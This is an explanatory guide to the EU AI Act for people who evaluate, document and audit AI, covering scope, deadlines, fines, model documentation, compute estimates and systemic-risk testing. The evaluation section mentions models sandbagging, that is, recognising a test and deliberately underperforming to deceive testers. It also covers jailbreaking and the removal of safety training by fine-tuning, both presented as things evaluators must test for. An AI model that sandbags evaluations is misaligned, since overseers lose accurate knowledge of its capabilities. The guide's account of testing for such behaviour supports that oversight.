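# What the EU AI Act asks of people who evaluate, document and audit AI

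## How the Act works and when its duties apply

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages, the last in August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, changing many details and moving several deadlines. The two institutions signed it on 8 July 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. Secondary sources sometimes give different dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May, but the Official Journal gives 16 June for Parliament's position and 29 June for the Council's decision.

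Legislators modelled the Act on EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Such laws set out what a product must achieve and leave the methods to others. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no figure and specifies no test. Experts in the European standards bodies then write standards that describe what to measure, on what data, and how to record it. The company that sells the product chooses its methods (from a standard or elsewhere), runs the tests, writes up the results and declares that the product complies. It then affixes the CE marking, which is also found on chargers and toys. For many products, no outsider looks at the evidence before sale, though national market surveillance authorities can demand it afterwards.

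Under the Act, technical work becomes legal evidence. If an engineer designs or records a test badly, the company has not shown that it complies, however good the product is.

### Models and systems

The Act sets different duties and dates for models and for systems. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A general-purpose AI model, typically a large language model, can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

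Some general-purpose models carry systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable of these models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. A model is presumed to carry systemic risk if the compute used to train it exceeds a threshold.

The duties for an AI system depend on how it is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The next tier is high-risk systems, followed by systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are not talking to a human. While preparing its proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall into none of these groups. Those systems carry no specific duties apart from the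 literacy duty described below.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas and includes CV-sorting software and credit scoring. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in Annex I, if that law requires an outside check of the product. The 2026 amendments narrowed this second category. An AI feature that only assists the user or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has also moved to its own regulation, which will take over the corresponding AI requirements by August 2028.

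A company can be under both sets of rules, for example if it trains a language model and sells a recruitment tool built on it. Its duties for the model have applied since 2025, but those for the tool will not apply until the end of 2027. Only the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises models (in law, any reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission). National authorities supervise most systems. But since the amendments, the AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the maker of the underlying model, so it would supervise this recruitment tool too.

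### How a company proves compliance

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider does this itself or has it done by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state. The evidence goes into the technical documentation, a written record from which an authority or notified body can judge compliance. Smaller companies may give the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept.

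A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act's standards. Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, but Article 40 gives high-risk systems and general-purpose models that do so a presumption of conformity with the Act. This presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (Springlex, *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*).

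The presumption determines whether the provider or the authority has to make the case. If a provider has tested robustness exactly as a cited standard prescribes, an authority that doubts the system must show that it falls short of the legal requirement. Without the standard, the provider has to persuade the authority first that its test was a sound way to measure robustness, and then that the result was good enough. An authority can still rebut the presumption, and a standard on one subject, such as quality management, gives no presumption about another, such as accuracy. The protection is also mostly theoretical for now. In October 2026, Parliament's researchers counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, and no Commission request yet for any standard on general-purpose models.

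Providers of those models can instead use the Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, to show that they meet their duties, provided the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The code does not create a presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council confirmed in the recitals of the 2026 amendments. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission presents the code as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards. That may be fair for everyday use, but in a dispute the provider would not have the presumption.

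Two other terms come from evaluation practice and are not defined in Article 3. An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the provider that tests the provider's model. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

### Who carries the duties

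Most duties fall on providers. A provider is the company or body that builds a model or system, or has it built, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges. Deployers, which are organisations that use an AI system in their work, have fewer duties. Importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the EU representatives of foreign providers also have some duties.

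The Act can apply to providers and deployers outside the EU. In the marked-up text of the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 2 covers anyone who places a system or model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* also includes a rule that applies the Act to foreign providers and deployers if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

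This list doesn't include people who test, document or audit AI for a living. The Act requires no licence or exam for individual evaluators, and it makes companies liable for what their evaluators do. If an engineer botches a safety evaluation, her employer can be fined under the Act, but any consequences for her depend on her contract and national law. A lone developer who sells a system under his own name can be liable himself, because a provider can be a natural person. Notified bodies need a designation and can be fined, but both apply to the organisation rather than its individual staff.

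The Act affects outside suppliers mainly through contracts. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies models, tools, services or components used or integrated in the system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. It is not obvious from the wording whether a firm that only sells testing counts as such a third party.

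The amendments also spell out what a provider must do when another company turns its system into a high-risk one and so becomes the new provider. The original provider must hand over documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### AI literacy

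Article 4 comes closest to a general rule on staff competence, and the 2026 amendments weakened it. It originally required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. They must now take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council justified the change on the grounds that the original duty burdened smaller companies and that one strict duty was difficult to fit to every kind of provider and deployer.

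The duty still covers everyone who operates or uses AI systems on the company's behalf, including contractors. The measures must take account of these people's technical knowledge, experience and training, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people the company will use it on. A team that tests recruitment software will need different training from the recruiters who use it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

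### The timetable

The table gives the dates as they stand after the amendments.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement against model providers, including fines; transparency duties; enforcement of the bans and of AI literacy |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on sale before 2 August 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated |
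| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's own large IT systems, if in place before 2 August 2027 |

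For a year, model providers had duties under the Act but nobody could fine them for breaching those duties. This was because the article on fines for model providers was the only part of the penalties chapter that did not start to apply in August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. That year ended on 2 August 2026, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives as the start of enforcement.

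Legislators postponed the high-risk dates because standards and national authorities were late. According to slides on the amending proposal in the document register of the Council of the EU, no AI system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. A company that assesses its recruitment tool in December 2026 is therefore preparing for a duty it does not yet have.

The Act treats older general-purpose models differently from older high-risk systems. A general-purpose model that was on the market before August 2025 has to comply by 2 August 2027, however old it is; Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the rule. An older high-risk system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after the rules start, or if it is intended for public authorities, in which case the 2030 deadline applies. A provider that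 lawfully sold even one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

So a private-sector recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market indefinitely without a conformity assessment. That exemption may not last in practice, because software changes often and a "significant" change in design would end it. Article 3 does not define that phrase, although it does define a related term, "substantial modification". The cut-off date also needs interpretation, because the transition rule refers to one date of application and there are now two. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, takes each class of system to have its own cut-off date, which fits the recitals. The European Commission's FAQ page still gives the old cut-off of August 2026.

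### The scale of the fines

Where the table gives both an amount and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the limit is the higher of the two. The figures for systems come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, those for models from the European Commission's *Article 101*, and those for EU institutions from the law firm CMS.

| Who and for what | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Anyone who breaks one of the bans | €35 million or 7% |
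| Providers, deployers, importers, distributors and representatives in breach of their duties for AI systems; notified bodies in breach of theirs | €15 million or 3% |
| Anyone who gives authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information on request | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Providers of general-purpose AI models | €15 million or 3% |
| EU institutions | €1.5 million for the bans, €750,000 otherwise |

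For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% comes to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is instead the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million can be fined at most €600,000 for breaching its duties as provider of a high-risk system. The article on model providers has no such rule, so if the same start-up released a general-purpose model, its maximum fine would be €15 million.

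The Commission can fine a model provider only for intentional or negligent conduct. The grounds include breaching the Act's rules, giving misleading answers to a request for information, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing it access to the model for an evaluation. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company whose AI system it supervises, of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, until the company cooperates.

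Each member state's own rules set the penalty for breaching Article 4, on literacy, because the article is not on the list of provisions that carry the €15 million fine. For companies under the AI Office's supervision, however, the €15 million tier covers any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 4.

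## Documenting a general-purpose model

Suppose a company is about to train a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on 15 trillion tokens (the fragments of words it learns from). The engineer writing the legal record first has to settle whether the model counts as general-purpose. The legal definition contains no numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide one. A model probably counts if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The company's model would be well above that threshold. However, a model trained with ten times the threshold compute purely to transcribe speech is too narrow to count, and a model below the threshold counts if it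 is unusually versatile. The guidelines don't bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

She should start documenting the model before training begins. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the main pre-training run, and it treats any later changes the company makes, before or after release, as work on the same model. A model kept in-house may still be covered, because the Commission also regards a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

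### Who receives what

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current official text, requires providers to produce technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content.

Providers give the technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only on request. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the list of minimum contents, which includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, design choices, training data, compute and energy use. The appropriate level of detail depends on the model's size and risk profile. Providers of models with systemic risk must also write safety reports, which are the evaluation team's work.

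The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* is more practical because companies that build on the model have different needs. It covers the tools needed to integrate the model, how the model works with outside hardware and software, and the maximum size of inputs and outputs, such as the context window (how much text the model can take in at once). The information must let these companies understand the model's limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. For example, a firm that builds a recruitment tool on the model would struggle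 to test the tool properly without knowing what the model does badly. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

Providers must give the public a summary of their training data, following the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They must give the types of data and the size of the datasets, list large public datasets, describe private ones, and say whether they trained on their own users' data. For scraped material, they must also name the crawlers (the programs that collected it), give the collection period and describe the content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. PYMNTS reports that they must also list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content scraped, or the top 5% for smaller companies.

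The summary is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights. A newspaper can look for its domain in the list, but it can't tell from a domain name which articles the provider used. For models released before August 2025, the Commission accepts gaps in the summary where the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, if the provider discloses and justifies them.

### From legal text to form fields

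The annexes are short and leave much open, such as what counts as an adequate description of a training process. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns them into a *Model Documentation Form* that companies signing the Code of Practice can fill in. The recommended lengths are 400 words for the training process, 200 for the reasons behind the main design choices, and 20 for the architecture. Crosses beside each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The AI Office and national authorities get the information on request, through the AI Office, which must state the legal basis and purpose of the request. Downstream companies should get theirs without having to ask.

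Most fields need only someone who knows the project. A few need measurement, and the required precision depends on the reader:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training, testing and validation data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not included |
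| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip use | A range in months | Not included |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training energy, in megawatt-hours | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |
| Compute to run the model on a stated task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not included |

The energy figure is the least reliable of these numbers. A company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used. It can estimate the figure from the computing resources, or enter "N/A" and say what information it lacks. The Commission can prescribe a method by delegated act, a legal instrument for filling in or amending details of a law. But it put energy reporting on hold for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026),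 which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Without a common method, providers each describe their own, and their figures are hard to compare.

Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the form has no field for them. An engineer who fills in every box should therefore attach the results separately. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, she must also update the form as the model changes and keep the old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

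### Estimating training compute

The compute figure is the most important one in the form because it determines whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

For a large language model of the usual transformer design, the Commission's guidelines offer an approximation:

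C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter when the model processes a token and about four more when the training procedure works backwards to correct the model. If the model trains on the same text several times, the tokens in it count each time.

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.
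- 400 billion parameters: 6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold.

The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. For the smaller model, that gives a range of 4.4 to 8.2 × 10²⁴, all of which is below the threshold.

The engineer can check her result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. At that rate, the smaller model needs about 3.5 million chip-hours, or 147,000 chip-days. She also needs this figure for the training-time field. If the logged chip time is much higher, the formula has probably missed something.

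The formula for estimating training compute fits only "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so using the total parameter count overstates the compute. The formula also covers only training on a fixed body of text, whereas the threshold applies to cumulative compute. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

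If a company generates synthetic training data with another model and does not publish it, the compute used to generate that data counts toward the threshold, including the compute for discarded samples. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token. If the company used the 400-billion-parameter model to generate training text for the smaller one, about 4.6 trillion tokens, kept or discarded, would use up the 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations that the smaller model has left before the threshold.

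The guidelines never mention by name reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The compute used to update the model certainly counts, and the compute used to generate the attempts should count too under the general rule, since the model could not have learned without them. But the provider need not count the compute used to train a separate reward model that scores the attempts.

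For merged models, providers add up the compute used to train all the models they combined. Merging two models trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each gives 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold even if the merged model is no larger than either original. In distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, providers don't count the compute used to train the larger model. They also leave out compute used for safety testing, exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results they discard.

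### Notifying the Commission, and arguing back

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate their compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main training run. The company planning the 400-billion-parameter model would therefore have to notify before training it. For the smaller model, the engineer keeps a running total, because later fine-tuning could still take it over the threshold. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, advises providers to check that their compliance documents are consistent, and the compute figure is an obvious thing to check first.

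The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, which must supply evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, such as benchmark results (or forecasts, if the model isn't trained yet). This is likely to be harder the further the model exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't support the argument because, in the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good mitigations is still a model with systemic risk. Filing the argument doesn't suspend any duties. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end on the day the provider is told, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

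The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The Act does not specify when fine-tuning turns a customer into a provider. The Commission says it does so when it changes the model significantly, and its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes about one five-thousandth of that compute. The Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test.

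Customers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must instead use a third of 10²³, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model carries systemic risk. With the lower figure, a customer of our engineer's company would become a provider after fine-tuning on about 79 billion tokens rather than 5 trillion. The *Model Documentation Form* gives downstream companies a range for the number of parameters, but not the compute or the amount of data. So unless the provider publishes more than the form requires, its customers may face the stricter test.

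A customer who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the additional duties.

### What open-source release exempts

If the company releases the smaller model as open source, it does not have to write the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. A non-EU company also does not need a representative in the EU. The company still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs the full record even if it is open source.

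Many models that people call "open" won't qualify. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the weights, architecture and usage information must be public. A model doesn't qualify if its licence limits it to research or requires large users to pay, or if it is available only on the provider's own website with advertising. The Commission does allow proportionate safety restrictions on especially risky uses.

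### Is compute the right measure?

The Act is concerned with what a model can do, which compute measures only indirectly because it is an input. Better data or algorithms can make one model far more capable than another trained with the same compute. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It defends the measure mainly on the practical grounds that a provider can calculate compute fairly easily, and can do so before training, when there is no model to test. The number also creates only a presumption, which providers can rebut, and the Commission can designate other models that the presumption doesn't cover.

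This defence is stronger for models above the 10²⁵ compute threshold than for those below it. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold but is weak has good reason to say that it is weak. But a provider with a very capable model below the threshold has no duty to notify anyone, since the compute thresholds are currently the only triggers, so the Commission or its panel would have to identify the model. Distillation makes such models more likely, because the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total.

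Most of the political pressure has come from the opposite worry, that the threshold catches too many models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. By the following spring, tens of models looked set to exceed the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

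Whether that makes 10²⁵ too low depends on the threshold's purpose. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise, so a fixed number covers more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced. There is less reason to raise the number if the purpose is to identify models that are dangerous in absolute terms. A model does not become less dangerous when others overtake it, and because algorithms have improved, 10²⁵ operations probably produce a more capable model now than they did in 2023.

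The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis, but by April it had not committed to an update. The threshold appears to have been unchanged as of early December 2026.

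## Evaluating a systemic-risk model inside the company that built it

The company's 400-billion-parameter model is above the compute threshold, so the company has duties under Article 55 as well as Article 53. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists notification, risk assessment and mitigation, and incident reporting. Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity. The wording that matters most to the evaluation team, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires the provider to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model or try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

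Those demands are hard to meet together, because standards take years to agree and the state of the art in testing language models changes within months. No harmonised standard for these evaluations exists, so in practice an in-house evaluator works from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter, drafted by independent experts, sets out ten commitments that run from planning the tests to reporting accidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

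### Who has signed, and what a signature is worth

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list.

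A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show another way that it meets them. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, say signatories may face fewer audits and easier information requests. But the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

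The 2026 amendments settled the Code's legal standing by rewriting Article 56(6). Before that, the Commission could give a code general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act, which is legally binding. The European Parliament and Council removed that power, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect anyway. The Commission must now assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publish its assessment. In doing so, it must take utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission and the Board have confirmed that the current Code is adequate, so a signatory can rely on it to show compliance, but doing so does not create a presumption of conformity.

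### Writing the rules before the results

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. Since notification normally comes before the main training run, a new signatory has to choose its decision rules before it has any results. The signatory gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

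For the evaluation team, the most important parts of the framework are the risk tiers, the safeguards the company will need at each tier, and the trigger points for testing. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute or a wider release. The team runs lighter tests at each one, often automated, which need not meet the Code's full standards. The company must complete a full assessment before release, and again if it has reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold.

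The company must also estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It reviews the framework at least every 12 months after releasing the model, checking whether the rules are still good enough and whether staff followed them.

### Choosing the risks to test

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse.
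- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks, using a list that includes privacy, public mental health and concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

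For each risk, the team writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. One might describe a small criminal group using the model to break into hospital networks. The team can use that scenario to work out which skills to test, what tools the attackers would have and how many attempts they could make. It would learn little of this from a test of general programming ability.

### What counts as a proper evaluation

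Before testing, the team gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as research literature, past incidents and expert opinion. It then chooses its methods. Samwald and colleagues list question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (attacks by testers playing the adversary), and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a dangerous task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks can reveal only problems that someone thought of in advance.

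The methods must be at least state of the art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond what providers accept as best practice. A less advanced method is acceptable only if it conclusively rules out the risk. So a team can't justify a weak test by saying its competitors use it too.

The Code divides scientific rigour into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate within the test setting. A team can support it with a large enough sample, repeated runs under different conditions, checks that the test questions were not in the training data, and a close reading of what the model did. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside that setting, so the team should document how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means someone else with the same data, code and settings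 would get consistent results.

When eliciting the model's capabilities, the team must minimise the risk of underestimating them and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging, which means recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. The team can adjust the prompts, the tools, the software around the model and the computing time per task, or fine-tune the model. At a minimum, its elicitation must match what the attackers in the scenario could manage, and the test setup must match the way people are likely to use the model. A company that plans to sell a coding agent with internet access, for example, can't rely only on tests in a chat window.

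The team must also test the safeguards, including under attack. Evaluators try to jailbreak the model (trick it into ignoring its rules) or remove its safety training by fine-tuning. They must consider whether each safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to weaken. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. For example, a company that relies on a filter to stop its model from helping attackers needs much better evidence about the filter than a company whose model couldn't help them anyway.

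The evaluation team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the particular risk. The Code gives three indicative qualifications:

- a relevant PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience;
- having designed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

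These are examples, and the Code applies them to the team's expertise, so an engineer without a PhD can still do the work.

The company must give the team enough time to design, debug, run and analyse its tests. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, and the company has to build that time into its release schedule. The compute budget must cover long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The team also needs engineers who can fix bugs and find cases where the model refused a task it could have done, because both problems make the model look less capable than it is.

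Evaluators need much more access to the model than customers get. Where appropriate, they should have its internal activations, its gradients (the signals used to adjust it in training), its raw output scores and its written reasoning. They should also have the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that hasn't learned to refuse. They also need the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results. A helpful-only model is dangerous if left unsecured, so the company has to secure the evaluations. In most cases, the company must also bring in independent evaluators.

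### From test scores to a decision

A test score measures how often a model solved some tasks. To turn it into a risk estimate, the team models how the model's abilities could lead to the harm in the scenario, then estimates how likely and how severe that harm is. The Code allows the team to express the result in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and damages in euros, or in labels such as "moderate" or "critical". A team can therefore spend weeks measuring a success rate precisely and then report the resulting risk only as a label.

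The company compares the results with its risk tiers. For the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers that refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one tier the model hasn't reached. It then applies a safety margin to allow for what the assessment may have missed. For example, the model might improve after testing, or attackers might find a way round the safeguards.

If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, or is likely to become so soon, the company must fix the problem before going ahead. It can withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers further development and use as well as release, so an unacceptable result can require a company to stop training.

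### How much can 12 out of 100 tell the company?

Suppose the team gives the model 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each, and it solves 12. The company's framework puts a model in a higher tier, with stricter safeguards, if it can solve at least 15% of such tasks. (The 15% is invented, because the Code sets no figure.) The model's raw score of 12% keeps it in the lower tier.

But the 100 tasks are only a sample of those the team could have set. The Wilson interval is one standard way to express the resulting uncertainty:

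(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%, so the true rate could well be above 15%. A model with a true rate of exactly 15% would succeed on 12 or fewer of the 100 tasks about a quarter of the time.

A cautious company would treat the tier as reached, or run more tasks. If the model solved 120 out of 1,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 10% to 14%, and the company would have a decent case for the lower tier. This assumes the tasks are independent, since a thousand small variations on the same 20 problems would provide much less evidence. The Code lists sample size and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a real effect) as ways to show internal validity, but gives no minimum for either.

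Repeated attempts can change the decision even more. If each attempt at a task independently has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.12)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72

The model that looked safely below 15% now solves 72% of the tasks. Replacing 12% with the ends of the earlier interval gives a range of about 52% to 89%, all far above the tier.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. If the model always solves the same 12 tasks and can never solve the other 88, ten attempts still give 12%. If it has a 24% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts give about 47%. A single attempt at each task gives the same average in all three cases, so the team can't tell them apart without running the repeats.

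The right figure for setting the tier depends on the scenario. An attacker probing a website can retry with little effort and sees at once whether an attempt worked, so the ten-attempt figure applies. Someone following a model's advice on making a pathogen might need weeks in a laboratory to check each answer, so the single-attempt figure may be more realistic. The Code's rule that elicitation must match the attackers' abilities also supports choosing the figure by scenario. Monitoring can limit the number of attempts, for example by catching an attacker after the third failure, but the company then needs evidence that the monitoring works.

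The effect grows when an attack has several steps. With three steps of this difficulty and one attempt at each, the model completes the attack about 0.2% of the time. If the attacker can make up to ten attempts at each step and recognise success before moving on, the model completes it about 38% of the time. Someone who saw only the first figure would probably call the risk negligible.

This arithmetic doesn't correct for weak elicitation. If the team used poor prompts or gave the model the wrong tools, the evaluation would underestimate the model's capabilities, and adding tasks would only make that underestimate more precise.

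### Companies set their own thresholds

The Code gives no numerical limit for any of the four risks. A company with a lot of money at stake in a release therefore chooses its own pass mark, and two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach opposite decisions. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, alleged more broadly when the Code came out that the final text contained weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation.

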